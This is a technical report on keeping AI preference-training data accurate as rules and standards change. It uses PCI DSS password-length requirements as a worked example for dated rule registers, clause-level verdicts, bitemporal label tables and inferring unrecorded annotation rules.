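# Keeping preference data for AI training current with changing rules and standards

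## What preference data records, and how it goes out of date

Preference data records which of two answers somebody judged better. Developers use it late in building a large language model, when the model can already write fluent text on almost anything, to train it to favour some of its possible answers over others. Each entry in a preference dataset, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a label that marks one response as better.

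Annotators, the people who assign the labels, seldom rely on taste alone. They follow rules set by a developer's guidelines, a law or a technical standard. When the rules change, the labels stay the same, and a model trained on them keeps favouring answers that the rules no longer support. Buying a new dataset after every change would fix this, but it is expensive. Lambert, in the book chapter *Preference Data*, puts the price of collecting human preferences well at hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions. There are cheaper repairs, but choosing among them requires some knowledge of what a label contains and what has gone wrong with it.

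### From a judgement to a label

In a hypothetical example, a shop owner asks an assistant what minimum password length the shop's payment system should enforce. Response A recommends eight characters, and response B recommends twelve. The security standard that applies to the shop requires eight. Under the developer's guidelines, annotators should prefer the compliant answer that burdens the shop least, so they choose A. Two years later, a new edition of the standard requires twelve. B should now be preferred, even though the prompt and both responses are unchanged.

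The labeling for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the forerunners of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early example of how people produce preference data. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the comparisons far outnumbered the roughly 33,000 prompts in this part of the data.

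Commercial practice has since become more elaborate. As Lambert describes it, the buyer and a data vendor first agree on instructions that cover corner cases and priorities, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The early batches are partly for calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of them. Some datasets therefore probably mix labels made under several drafts of the instructions, even before any outside rule changes. Annotators often mark their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the mark to a single bit before training.

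That reduction discards whether the winning response was correct or only better than the alternative shown. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a sample of a well-known Anthropic dataset contained pairs in which both responses were bad. In one, a user asks about robbing a neighbour's house and both responses help with the planning. The original annotators had no "both are bad" option, so they had to pick a winner on some other ground or at random. Someone reading the data later cannot tell such a pair from one in which the winner followed the rule and the loser broke it.

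Preference data also reflects gaps in the guidelines. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked responses to users who had written about self-harm. Some annotators favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is of no use to someone in another country. The instructions had not ruled out that choice, so these preferences became part of the data.

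### How a label trains a model

Training needs a way to turn "A is better than B" into a quantity that a computer can adjust. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to the same prompt $x$, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their scores. In full, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

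The scores are hidden, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to estimate them. For each pair, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, training reduces the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is small when the winner's score is well above the loser's. In the InstructGPT project, the reward model then scored new responses from the language model, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original version.

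Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal, a high average score minus a penalty for departing from the starting model, and wrote down the language model that achieves it exactly. Rearranging that solution expresses the score through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

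The term $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing beyond the language model and the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

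$D$ is the preference dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its pairs. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model made before training, so $h(y)$ is positive if training has made $y$ more likely and negative if less likely. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy, and the logarithms are natural.

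Suppose a model has trained for a while on the old label for the password pair, with $\beta = 0.1$, and $h$ is now 5 for the eight-character answer and −15 for the twelve-character answer. Values of that size are ordinary for whole responses, whose probability is a product over many words. The two scores are 0.5 and −1.5, their difference is 2, and the probability of the labelled order, $\sigma(2)$, is about 0.88. The loss on this pair is about 0.13, so the model has mostly learned it. When the new edition arrives and somebody swaps the label, the probability of the labelled order falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13, although the model and the text are the same. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model orders it, so the weight on this pair rises from 0.12 to 0.88, and training now pushes the model in the opposite direction.

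Neither formula includes a date, so both treat the dataset as a fixed sample from one set of preferences. If 70 of 100 near-identical pairs carry labels from the old edition and 30 carry the opposite label from the new one, the closest fit is a model that prefers the obsolete answer with probability 0.7. Training produces no error message, and the average loss may look ordinary.

### What the dataset leaves out

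It helps to write the label as a function of everything that went into it:

$$\ell = f(x,\, y_1,\, y_2,\, e,\, a,\, t)$$

The first three arguments are the prompt and the two responses. The others are the edition of the rules $e$, the annotator $a$ and the date $t$. The annotator can be a person or a judge model, which is a language model that labels in a person's place. The annotator and the date matter even when the edition is known, because people can interpret the same rules differently and their interpretations can change over time.

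Most datasets hold only $x$, $y_1$, $y_2$ and the result $\ell$, which are all the DPO formula needs. *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025), which aims to repair old data under changed rules, also starts with only triples of prompt, winner and loser. Outsiders usually can't recover the missing arguments because, according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

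In the InstructGPT project, helpfulness and harmlessness could conflict when a user asked for something potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training labels, but asked their labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A change in $e$ alone could therefore reverse the correct label for a pair of responses. Merging the two sets and keeping only the text and the winner would produce contradictions with no visible cause.

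*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) provides a more direct demonstration, using human-labelled pairs from Anthropic. For each pair, a trained component picked the five safety rules that mattered most, and an automatic labeller judged the pair again under those rules. This produced the "same data but new preference labels", and the experiment compared a reward model trained on the new labels with one trained on the originals. The text of the pairs stayed the same, so any difference between the two models is due to the labels. But the experiment changed both the rules ($e$) and the annotator ($a$), so it cannot show how much of the effect came from each.

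### Five causes of ageing

Drift is any change over time that makes old labels a worse guide to current judgements. The term is too broad to help someone plan a repair. Sen Sharma and colleagues' presentation slides list shifting regulations, cultural norms, institutional risk tolerance and rewritten annotation guidelines side by side, though a regulation, unlike a cultural norm, has a publication date. It is useful to separate five causes.

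*The text of the rule changes.* The password standard is a simple example, in which one number in one clause goes from eight to twelve. A developer's own guidelines also change, often for reasons internal to the work. Mu and colleagues note that safety data can go out of date when guidelines are updated for new model capabilities or user behaviour. In the InstructGPT project, labellers at first marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content.

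*The interpretation of the rule changes.* Suppose a clause requires a second proof of identity for "remote access". For years assessors take this to mean staff who log in from home. Then the standards body clarifies that an administrator at an office desk who logs in to a rented server elsewhere is also working remotely. Many labels are now wrong, although the wording of the clause is the same. This kind of change is easy to miss because interpretations are often recorded in places that nobody archives with the data, such as the chat room where OpenAI's researchers answered labellers' questions. Relabelling can also introduce inconsistent interpretations. *The Realignment Problem*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, lists "annotator interpretation drift" in its abstract among the difficulties of annotating again under revised guidelines.

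*Facts in the world change.* Annotators may follow a guideline to prefer answers that recommend software with current security support, and choose a response that recommends a product whose maker later withdraws support. The guideline and its meaning stay the same, but the label becomes wrong. According to Yeh and colleagues, questions whose answers depend on the date often concern politics, laws and technology. For an assistant that gives advice about rules, this cause overlaps with a change in the text of the rules, because a new edition is both the standard behind the label and a fact that the answer must get right.

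*People's values change.* Yeh and colleagues use inclusivity as an example. Cultural change, legal developments or new ethical arguments may shift what people count as inclusive, so that feedback from several years ago no longer matches present standards. Such a shift has no official announcement or exact date. Models trained on old judgements may also help to keep those judgements in force, a danger known as value lock-in.

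*The model now produces responses unlike those that annotators labelled.* An early model gives short, clumsy answers, and annotators compare those. Its successor never writes such answers, so it gains little from training on a pair of them, even if the label is correct. Lambert therefore recommends collecting preferences on responses from the current family of models. The effect can appear within a single training run. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) describes a test that scored 4,134 pairs by how useful each was for training at steps 50, 150 and 250. The rank correlation between the early and late orderings fell below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. A pair that the model already orders correctly with confidence contributes little, as the weight of 0.12 in the password example suggests. The labels in this test did not become false, so correcting labels alone would not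 fix the problem.

The methods below deal mainly with changes to a rule's text or its interpretation. Both kinds of change usually come with a document, such as a new edition or a published clarification. Comparing it with the old labels may reveal the affected pairs without the need to rejudge every pair. This report discusses the other causes where they limit a repair. Even a perfect record of the rules would not make all labels agree, because human judgements vary under fixed guidelines. The InstructGPT labellers, for example, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

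### Certification as a source of rules

Much of the research on preference data concerns what users like or what a society finds acceptable. Certification is a different and in some ways easier source of rules. It is a formal finding by an authorised assessor that a product, an organisation or a system meets a named edition of a standard. The standard's clauses are numbered and its editions are dated, so each label can be linked to the requirement it rests on and the text in force when it was made. A developer may reasonably call an answer a success if 80% of a sample of the public is content with it, but an assessor who finds one mandatory clause unmet may withhold the certificate however good the average is. Preference pairs are weak evidence that a clause has been met, because they record only that one response was preferred to another. If both responses in many pairs failed the standard,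 a model can reproduce every label in its dataset and still give answers that fail. Certification also involves judgement, since words such as "appropriate" or "regularly" leave the assessor plenty of room to interpret a clause, so changes of interpretation matter as much here as changes of text.

### Four meanings of "without retraining"

Many methods are said to update a model "without retraining", but the phrase can mean at least four things, and some require far more resources than others.

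Some updates need no new human labels. In TRACE, a method by Sen Sharma and colleagues, a language model checks the old preference pairs against the new rules. The model being updated is still trained afterward, which changes its weights.

It can mean no training from scratch. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys continual learning, the family of techniques that add new knowledge or preferences to an existing model while trying to preserve what it has already learned. The survey contrasts this with repeating the initial training on vast amounts of text, which is prohibitively expensive. This is a weak promise about preference data, because hardly anybody would retrain a language model from scratch when a clause changed.

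A stronger claim is that the developer need not repeat the whole alignment stage, the part of training that uses demonstrations and preferences to shape behaviour. Mu and colleagues assume a production setting in which the developer does repeat it, periodically fine-tuning a pretrained model to an updated specification, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning. Model editing tries to avoid this by altering selected weights to change particular outputs without affecting unrelated ones. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) accurately describes such edits as controlled updates "without requiring full retraining".

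In the strictest sense, updating a model without retraining means that no weights change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two safety classifiers that work this way. An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and never receives the text of the rule behind them, so it must be retrained when the rule changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard models receive the rule along with the content to judge each time, so a developer who revises the rule only has to supply the new text. The models had to be trained beforehand to do this well, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. Wang and colleagues consider retrieval, which fetches outside text while the model runs, unsuited to preferences. That judgment fits individual users' tastes better than written rules, which are already text that a system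 can fetch.

These meanings are not strictly ordered. A method that changes no weights also avoids repeating the alignment stage and training from scratch. Whether it needs human labels is a separate question, because a developer could have a judge model relabel everything and then run the entire alignment stage again. The table compares four approaches, counting only the work that a rule change itself requires, not the labels needed to test the result.

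| Approach | No new human labels | No training from scratch | No repeat of the alignment stage | No change to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic fine-tuning on fresh human preferences | No | Yes | No | No |
| Old pairs checked by a language model, then an update (TRACE) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Editing selected weights | Depends on the method | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rule-reading model given the new text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

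Each method in the following sections falls somewhere on this scale, and a claim that it works "without retraining" means little until it is clear where.

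## Recording rules and labels so that both can be revised

Before responding to a rule change, a developer has to establish what changed, on what date, and which labels relied on the old version. This requires a record of the rules and a record of the labels, and new entries in either must not overwrite old ones. The record of the rules needs more than an edition number, because the number alone often doesn't show what was binding.

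### How one edition of a standard replaces another

The shop owner's question about passwords has a real counterpart in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers businesses that store, process or transmit payment-card data. The PCI Security Standards Council (2022), the industry forum that writes the standard, published version 4.0 on 31 March 2022 to replace version 3.2.1. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the organisations that run compliance programmes, such as the card brands, decide who must comply, not the Council, and local law takes precedence where it conflicts with the standard.

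PCI DSS version 3.2.1 remained valid alongside its replacement for two years, until the PCI Security Standards Council retired it on 31 March 2024. The Council's *PCI DSS v3.2.1 is Retiring on 31 March 2024* explains that retirement does not change how long an assessment already passed under that version stays valid. An assistant that answers questions about a supplier's compliance may therefore need the text of a retired version.

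Most of the new requirements in 4.0 became binding much later than the edition itself. Sutcliffe (2023), in *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3*, counts 53 new requirements for all organisations and 11 more for service providers. Only 13 of these 64 applied immediately to assessments under 4.0. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Now is the Time for Organizations to Adopt the Future-Dated Requirements* (2024) gives 31 March 2025 as the effective date of the other 51. Until then they were optional best practices. Organisations could ask an assessor to check them, and the Council's *Countdown to PCI DSS v4.0* encouraged this for those that were ready.

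Password length was one of the 51. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 3.2.1 to 4.0* (2022) shows that Requirement 8.2.3, which set a minimum of seven characters, became Requirement 8.3.6, which sets a minimum of 12, or eight if the system does not support 12. The seven-character minimum stayed in force under both editions until 31 March 2025.

In June 2024 the PCI Security Standards Council issued PCI DSS version 4.0.1, a limited revision with no new requirements. The Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1* gave 31 December 2024 as the retirement date for version 4.0. Version 4.0 had introduced the 12-character password minimum, but it was retired three months before that minimum became mandatory. A label tagged "PCI DSS 4.0, 12 characters" therefore refers to a requirement that was never mandatory while 4.0 was active.

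| Date | Event | Minimum length in force |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2022 | Publication of 4.0; 3.2.1 remains valid | 7 |
| 31 March 2024 | Retirement of 3.2.1 | 7 |
| June 2024 | Publication of 4.0.1 | 7 |
| 31 December 2024 | Retirement of 4.0 | 7 |
| 31 March 2025 | 51 postponed requirements take effect | 12, or 8 if the system does not support 12 |

Requirement 8.3.6 also excludes user accounts on tills that can access only one card number at a time, and software accounts have their own rules. The shop owner asked about "the payment system", which could mean a cashier's login at the till or a manager's login in the back office. An annotator with only that prompt may be unable to tell whether recommending eight characters breaks the requirement, so the label format should let them record that they cannot tell.

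Version 4.0 also introduced a second way to meet most requirements. An organisation can do what the clause prescribes (the "defined approach"), or it can use other controls if they achieve a stated objective and it has analysed the risk (the "customized approach"). The objective of 8.3.6 is that an attacker cannot confirm a guessed password by brute force. Advice to use eight characters plus other strong controls may therefore be correct, but an answer that recommends only eight characters cannot be justified this way.

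Official interpretations of a standard can change between versions of the standard. The PCI Security Standards Council publishes answers to frequently asked questions and more than 60 guidance documents and supplements. The supplements cannot replace or extend the standard, but assessors and annotators may well read a clause differently after one appears. Some interpretations later enter the standard itself. The Council's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 4.0 to 4.0.1* (2024) lists updates to match recently published answers among the general changes. Those answers came out before version 4.0.1, so anyone who dates the interpretations from its release in June 2024 will date them too late.

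### Building the rule register

A rule register is a dated list of the clauses that labels refer to, with each clause's edition and period of validity. Building one starts with splitting the text into units that an answer can meet or break separately. Numbered requirements are the natural units, but some contain more than one test. Requirement 8.3.6 requires both a minimum length and a mixture of letters and digits, so a 12-letter password with no digit passes the length test but fails the mixture test. The register can give each test a suffix, such as 8.3.6-a and 8.3.6-b, so that a later change to the length does not affect verdicts about the mixture.

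The next step is to match clauses across editions. Clause numbers are unreliable for this. Clause 8.2.3 was the password-length rule in edition 3.2.1, but in edition 4.0 it covers service providers with remote access to customers' premises. If a label contains only "8.2.3", a program that looks it up in the current edition will return the wrong rule without raising an error. Each obligation therefore needs its own name, such as `password-length`, that stays the same when the number or wording changes.

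Some clauses have no single successor. Version 4.0 split the old Requirement 5.2, on anti-virus software, into three requirements for automatic updates, scans and logs. If an annotator recorded only "fails 5.2", without a reason, a reviewer cannot tell which of the three the answer would fail now. Version 4.0 also merged 8.1.6 and 8.1.7 into 8.3.4, so an answer meets the new clause only if it meets both parts. The register therefore needs to let a clause have several predecessors and successors. A text-comparison program can propose matches, but a person who knows the standard should confirm them.

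The last job is to mark what kind of change occurred, because this determines which old verdicts survive.

| Change | Example from PCI DSS | Old verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Protection of staff against phishing (5.4.1, new in 4.0) | None exist |
| Removed | Formal organisation-wide risk assessment (old 12.2, replaced in 4.0 by narrower analyses) | Lapse |
| Tightened | Minimum password length, from 7 to 12 | Failures stand; passes need checking |
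| Relaxed | Failed logins allowed before lockout, from 6 to 10 | Passes stand; failures need checking |
| Reworded | "A documented strategy" becomes "documentation of a plan" (12.3.3, in 4.0.1) | Stand |
| Reinterpreted | Control of wireless access points applies even where a company bans wireless (11.2.1) | Need checking in the cases the new reading covers |

These entries apply to a verdict on one response under one clause. The preference between two responses can change in other cases too, for example when both used to fail and one now passes. Removed clauses also need checking. The Council dropped old Requirement 1.1.4 because it was redundant, so another clause still contains the duty, and a verdict about it may need only a new reference.

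A publisher's own description of a change may not show whether labels need revising. The PCI Security Standards Council sorts changes to its standard into "evolving requirement", "clarification or guidance" and "structure or format". Version 3.2.1 required organisations to install critical security patches within a month of release. Version 4.0 extended this to "critical or high-security" patches, which the Council called an evolving requirement. Version 4.0.1 went back to critical vulnerabilities only, but the Council called this a clarification and noted that the revision contained no evolving requirements. The first change made the rule stricter and the second loosened it, so both could affect labels on advice about patches, but a search for evolving requirements would find only the first.

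Even the first was easy to miss, because the Council published its summary of changes in March 2022 but added the patching change only in a correction that December. The Council warns in the summary that the list is incomplete and that readers should review the whole standard. A register therefore has to be compiled from the full texts and then checked against the summary.

The patching rule also shows why developers should keep old verdicts. Verdicts made under 3.2.1 about how quickly to install critical patches looked obsolete in 2022 but became useful again in 2024. A developer who had overwritten them would have had to pay for them again.

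### Rules that AI developers write for themselves

Developers' own behaviour documents are harder to put in a register. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024. It dates each version, and since February 2025 it has kept the text in a public repository, where anyone can compare two versions line by line. But the text consists of headed prose passages with example conversations, and the examples act as interpretations of those passages. If OpenAI replaced an example and left the passage above it alone, the right label for similar conversations might change even though the rule appeared unchanged.

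Anthropic's first published constitution for its Claude models, from May 2023, was a list of short principles, most of which could serve as clauses. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a long document that explains its reasons, leaves much to the model's judgement and sets only a few absolute limits. With this document, it is not obvious which clause a slightly evasive answer breaks. A label can still refer to a passage if whoever keeps the register gives each passage an identifier and stores its exact text. The reason field then has to include the judgement that links the passage to the answer, and these labels will probably need more checking after a revision than labels based on a number.

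PCI DSS has an effective date that binds everyone it covers, but publishing a behaviour document doesn't change models already in use, which can follow an older version for as long as people use them. For a behaviour document, the register should therefore record the date annotators started applying the text and list the models trained on those labels. If annotators work from internal guidelines that differ from the public document, the register should record the internal guidelines as the rule.

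### Keeping texts and verdicts apart

If a dataset stores the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response in one row, changing the preference means rewriting the row. It is better to keep the texts in one table, the judgements in a second and the register of rules in a third.

| Table | Contents of a row | After a rule change |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Prompt, response A, response B, the source of each response | No change |
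| Rules | Permanent name, edition, clause number, exact text, exclusions, objective, predecessors, type of change, binding dates | New row |
| Labels | Item, rule row, verdict on each response, reason, annotator, date judged, valid from, valid until | New row; old row stays |

The verdict field needs at least four values: meets, fails, does not apply and cannot tell. The reason can be one sentence, such as "8 is below 12, and nothing suggests that the system cannot support 12". If a later edition drops the exception for older systems, a search of the reasons will find the verdicts that depended on it. The annotator field should identify a person by a code and a judge model by its exact version and instructions, because one with new instructions is in effect a new annotator.

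Suppose the shop owner's prompt makes clear that the question concerns office staff and a system that accepts long passwords. Responses A and B again recommend eight and 12 characters, and the register lists the developer's preference for the less burdensome compliant answer as `least-burden`. The label table might then contain these rows, with the reason and annotator left out to save space:

| No. | Rule | A | B | Judged | Valid from | Valid until |
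|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `password-length`: 7 characters (8.3.6, interim note, edition 4.0) | Meets | Meets | 14 June 2023 | 31 March 2022 | 31 March 2025 |
| 2 | `least-burden` (developer's guidelines, edition 2) | Better | Worse | 14 June 2023 | 1 January 2023 | Open |
| 3 | `password-length`: 12 characters (8.3.6, edition 4.0.1) | Fails | Meets | 2 June 2025 | 31 March 2025 | Open |

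A program creates preference pairs by first comparing the responses' verdicts under the standard. A response that meets every applicable clause beats one that fails any of them. If both meet the standard, the program ranks them by the guideline. If both fail, it produces no pair, since a model should not learn to favour either answer.

In 2023 both responses complied, and A won only on the guideline. If the record had said only "A is better", a later reader might easily have supposed that the standard favoured eight characters. With separate verdicts, the rule change requires adding only the third row. The judgement about burden in the second row still holds, so nobody needs to make it again.

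### Why each label needs two dates

A label has a date on which somebody made the judgement and a period during which the judgement is correct. The date and the start of the period are often months apart. In the example, the 12-character rule took effect on 31 March 2025, but an annotator did not apply it to this pair until 2 June. An assessor might ask about a model trained on 15 April, including which answer was right on that day and which labels the developer had then. The developer could not answer both questions if the table had only one date.

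Databases that track both kinds of date are called bitemporal. The following query takes two days as input. `:rule_day` is the day whose rules should apply, and the query ignores judgements made after `:known_day`.

```sql
SELECT item_id, rule_name, verdict_a, verdict_b
FROM (
  SELECT l.*,
         ROW_NUMBER() OVER (
           PARTITION BY item_id, rule_name
           ORDER BY judged_on DESC, label_id DESC
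         ) AS n
  FROM labels AS l
  WHERE valid_from <= :rule_day
    AND valid_until > :rule_day
    AND judged_on <= :known_day
) AS candidates
WHERE n = 1;
```

The inner query finds every judgement that applies on the chosen day and existed by the cut-off. It then numbers the judgements for each item and rule from newest to oldest, and the last line keeps only the newest. A period with no end date needs a distant date in `valid_until`, such as 31 December 9999.

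With the rule day and the cut-off both set to 1 February 2025, the query returns rows 1 and 2, and A wins. With the rule day at 15 April 2025 and the cut-off at 1 July, it returns rows 2 and 3, and B wins. With both set to 15 April, it returns only row 2, because the old verdict on password length has expired and nobody has made the new one yet. The export program must check for missing verdicts and leave out any pair that lacks a required one. If it used the burden guideline alone here, it would pick A again, which is the obsolete answer.

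This gap was avoidable because the Council announced the date three years in advance. Annotators could have judged the pair in November 2024 and entered a period starting on 31 March 2025. The row would then have applied from that day without affecting exports for earlier rule days.

If somebody corrects a mistake in an old verdict, the corrected row must end when the old rule ended. Otherwise the query will return it instead of newer verdicts because the correction is more recent. If a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches, the cut-off should use the delivery date, because the developer did not have the labels before then. During a transition between editions, a question can have two correct answers on the same day. In June 2023 a business assessed under 3.2.1 had to install critical patches within a month, while one assessed under 4.0 also had to install high-security patches. For such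 a day the query must also filter by edition, which the prompt or the system around it has to supply.

Even a published date can be ambiguous. The standard describes 8.3.6 as a best practice until 31 March 2025, "after which it will be required", which suggests that 1 April is the first binding day. But Sutcliffe's timeline gives 31 March as the date the postponed requirements take effect. A one-day difference rarely matters for training data, but everyone who writes to the register should use the same convention and record which document it came from.

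### What a clause-level label preserves

Few public datasets have a layout like this, but some record much more than a preference. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Ji, Hong and colleagues at Peking University (2024), contains about 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and 166,800 preferences. Each response has its own safety label, which covers three levels of severity and 19 categories of harm, including privacy violation, cybercrime and copyright issues. For part of the data, annotators also judged separately which response was more helpful and which was less harmful.

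This structure makes some revisions much easier. If a developer's privacy rules change, it can search the privacy category for the responses that annotators flagged, and the separate judgements of helpfulness remain usable. The labels can also mark both responses as unsafe. Several experiments on updating models start from this dataset for that reason. But a category is much broader than a clause, so the label "privacy violation" does not identify the provision that a response would break, and it records no edition or period of validity. The search will also miss responses that only a stricter new rule forbids, because annotators had no reason to flag them.

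In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven experts in Islamic ethics, theology and law spent about a year building Arabic and English training data from a set of principles that their senior members had written. They put questions to three language models at a time and marked each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable. If at least one answer was unacceptable, they kept the question and wrote or approved a good answer. They then paired each unacceptable answer with a good one, marking the good one as preferred. This produced 5,386 pairs from 2,243 questions, and experts had written the preferred answer in 91% of the pairs.

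The pairs are stronger evidence than ordinary preferences because experts judged each response separately and found that the winner met the framework and the loser did not. Many of these judgements also apply to more than one pair, since the dataset has only 2,357 different winners for its 5,386 pairs. One new verdict on a winning response would therefore settle the status of more than two pairs on average.

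The three marks still do not show which principle an answer broke. This matters because the experts refined the framework as they worked, so a judgement from the first month may rest on a different draft from one made in the twelfth. If the experts later changed their principle on presenting scholarly disagreement, the mark "unacceptable" would not help them find the answers that had failed for that reason, and they would have to search by topic or read them all.

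The evaluation suggests why the annotator field matters even when the rules are written down. The three senior experts who had turned the framework into guidelines compared models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model wrote which. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.142, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They could also choose "tie" or "both fail", which makes exact agreement harder, and all three leaned towards the newly trained models overall. Still, in data like these, a change of annotator could easily look like a change of rule.

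The preference pairs themselves added little detectable benefit. A model trained on the experts' example answers beat the baseline in 51.3% of judgements and lost in 14.4%. A model trained on both the examples and the preference pairs beat the one trained on examples alone in 28.0% of judgements and lost in 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This was a weak test of the pairs' value, because the new pairs made up less than 3% of all the preference data used. For now, the case for careful records is that they make revision cheaper and more reliable. There is no good evidence yet that better records by themselves make a better model.

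Sencar and colleagues also left out a few questions on which reviewers could not agree. This made the training data cleaner, but when a question has several plausible readings, its answer is more likely to change once somebody issues an official interpretation. It would be better to keep these questions in the item table with each expert's verdict and exclude them only from the training export.

### Hashes, snapshots and revisions

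A verdict applies to the exact text that was judged, and that text may change afterwards. In the Islamic ethics project, a language model corrected the grammar and style of answers after experts had approved them. The team also used a language model to translate the data so that every entry existed in Arabic and English, and reviewers checked 50 translated samples from each of the three groups. The edits were meant to preserve the meaning, and probably did in most cases, but much of the final dataset is text that no expert had judged in that form.

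A content hash, a short code computed from a text, makes such changes visible. The same text always gives the same code, and in practice any alteration gives a different one. PKU-SafeRLHF includes a 64-character SHA-256 hash for every response. If the hash serves as the identifier in the item table, nobody can edit a response and accidentally leave the old verdict attached to it. The edited text becomes a new item, with a link to the original and a note that its verdict is inherited. Because an extra space changes the hash just as a reversed meaning does, developers usually standardise spaces, line endings and character encoding before they compute it.

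Hashes protect individual texts, but to reproduce a whole training run, the developer also needs a snapshot, a frozen copy of the data the run used. The snapshot can list item hashes and winners instead of repeating the prompts and responses. It also needs the two dates given to the query, the version of the register, the rule for combining verdicts and a hash of the whole file. Somebody can then run the query again with the same dates and check that the result has the same hash. A mismatch means someone has altered an old row or the program for combining verdicts has changed.

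A dataset revision identifies the state of all the tables at one moment, like a saved version in a software project. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets, stores datasets as revisions, and a training program can request a specific one. If it requests the latest version instead, two runs a month apart may use different labels under the same dataset name.

Permanent records can conflict with a duty to erase personal data. If a prompt contains someone's medical history and that person is entitled to have it deleted, the developer has to remove the text from the item table and from any snapshot that contains it. The label row can remain, with a note that the text was deleted. A run that used the text is then no longer fully reproducible, but the note records the reason.

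### When nobody recorded the rules

Most existing preference data has no register behind it. One way to recover something is to infer the rules from the labels, which Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) call inverse constitutional AI, in a paper of that name. In ordinary constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and a language model uses it to judge responses. The inverse problem starts with the judgements and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce them:

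$$\hat{c} = \underset{c\,:\,|c| \le n}{\arg\max}\; \text{agreement}\big(\ell,\ \ell_M(c)\big)$$

Here $c$ is a list of at most $n$ principles, $\ell$ is the original labels, and $\ell_M(c)$ is the labels that a language model $M$ gives when told to follow $c$. Nobody can try every possible list, so the method starts by having a language model propose principles that might explain the choice in each labelled pair. A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records whether the principle favors the labelled winner, favors the loser or doesn't apply. The principles that predict the labels best make up the final list.

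The method worked in tests on artificial data, where the researchers knew the principles behind the labels. On human preferences, it helped most when the researchers had reversed the labels, so that the model's default judgments were wrong. It helped less with the original labels because a capable model already agreed with many of them without a list of principles. A high score on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that annotators followed the inferred principles, since the model may be relying on its default judgments.

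Another limit is that different rules can produce identical labels. Suppose a dataset contains many password questions, every response recommends eight characters or more, and annotators always chose the smaller number. Three rules fit every label: "prefer the least burdensome answer that meets a seven-character minimum", the same rule with an eight-character minimum, and "prefer the smaller number". No method can choose between them from the labels alone, because the dataset contains no pair that they would label differently. The rules would give different labels if a response recommended seven characters or the minimum rose to 12. If the data mixes labels from two editions, a short list of principles will tend to describe the majority and leave the rest as noise.

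Inferred principles are more useful as a draft for people to check. If the labels have dates, a developer can run the method on each period separately, look for principles that appear or disappear, and search old emails and annotator instructions for a change at about that time. Experts can also write new pairs on which the candidate rules give different answers, such as a choice between seven characters and eight, and ask the original annotators to judge them, if those annotators can still be found. A principle that passes these checks can be entered in the register as "inferred", with a note of the evidence. It should get a clause number only if somebody finds the document that the annotators used.

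## Measuring how many labels a rule change affects

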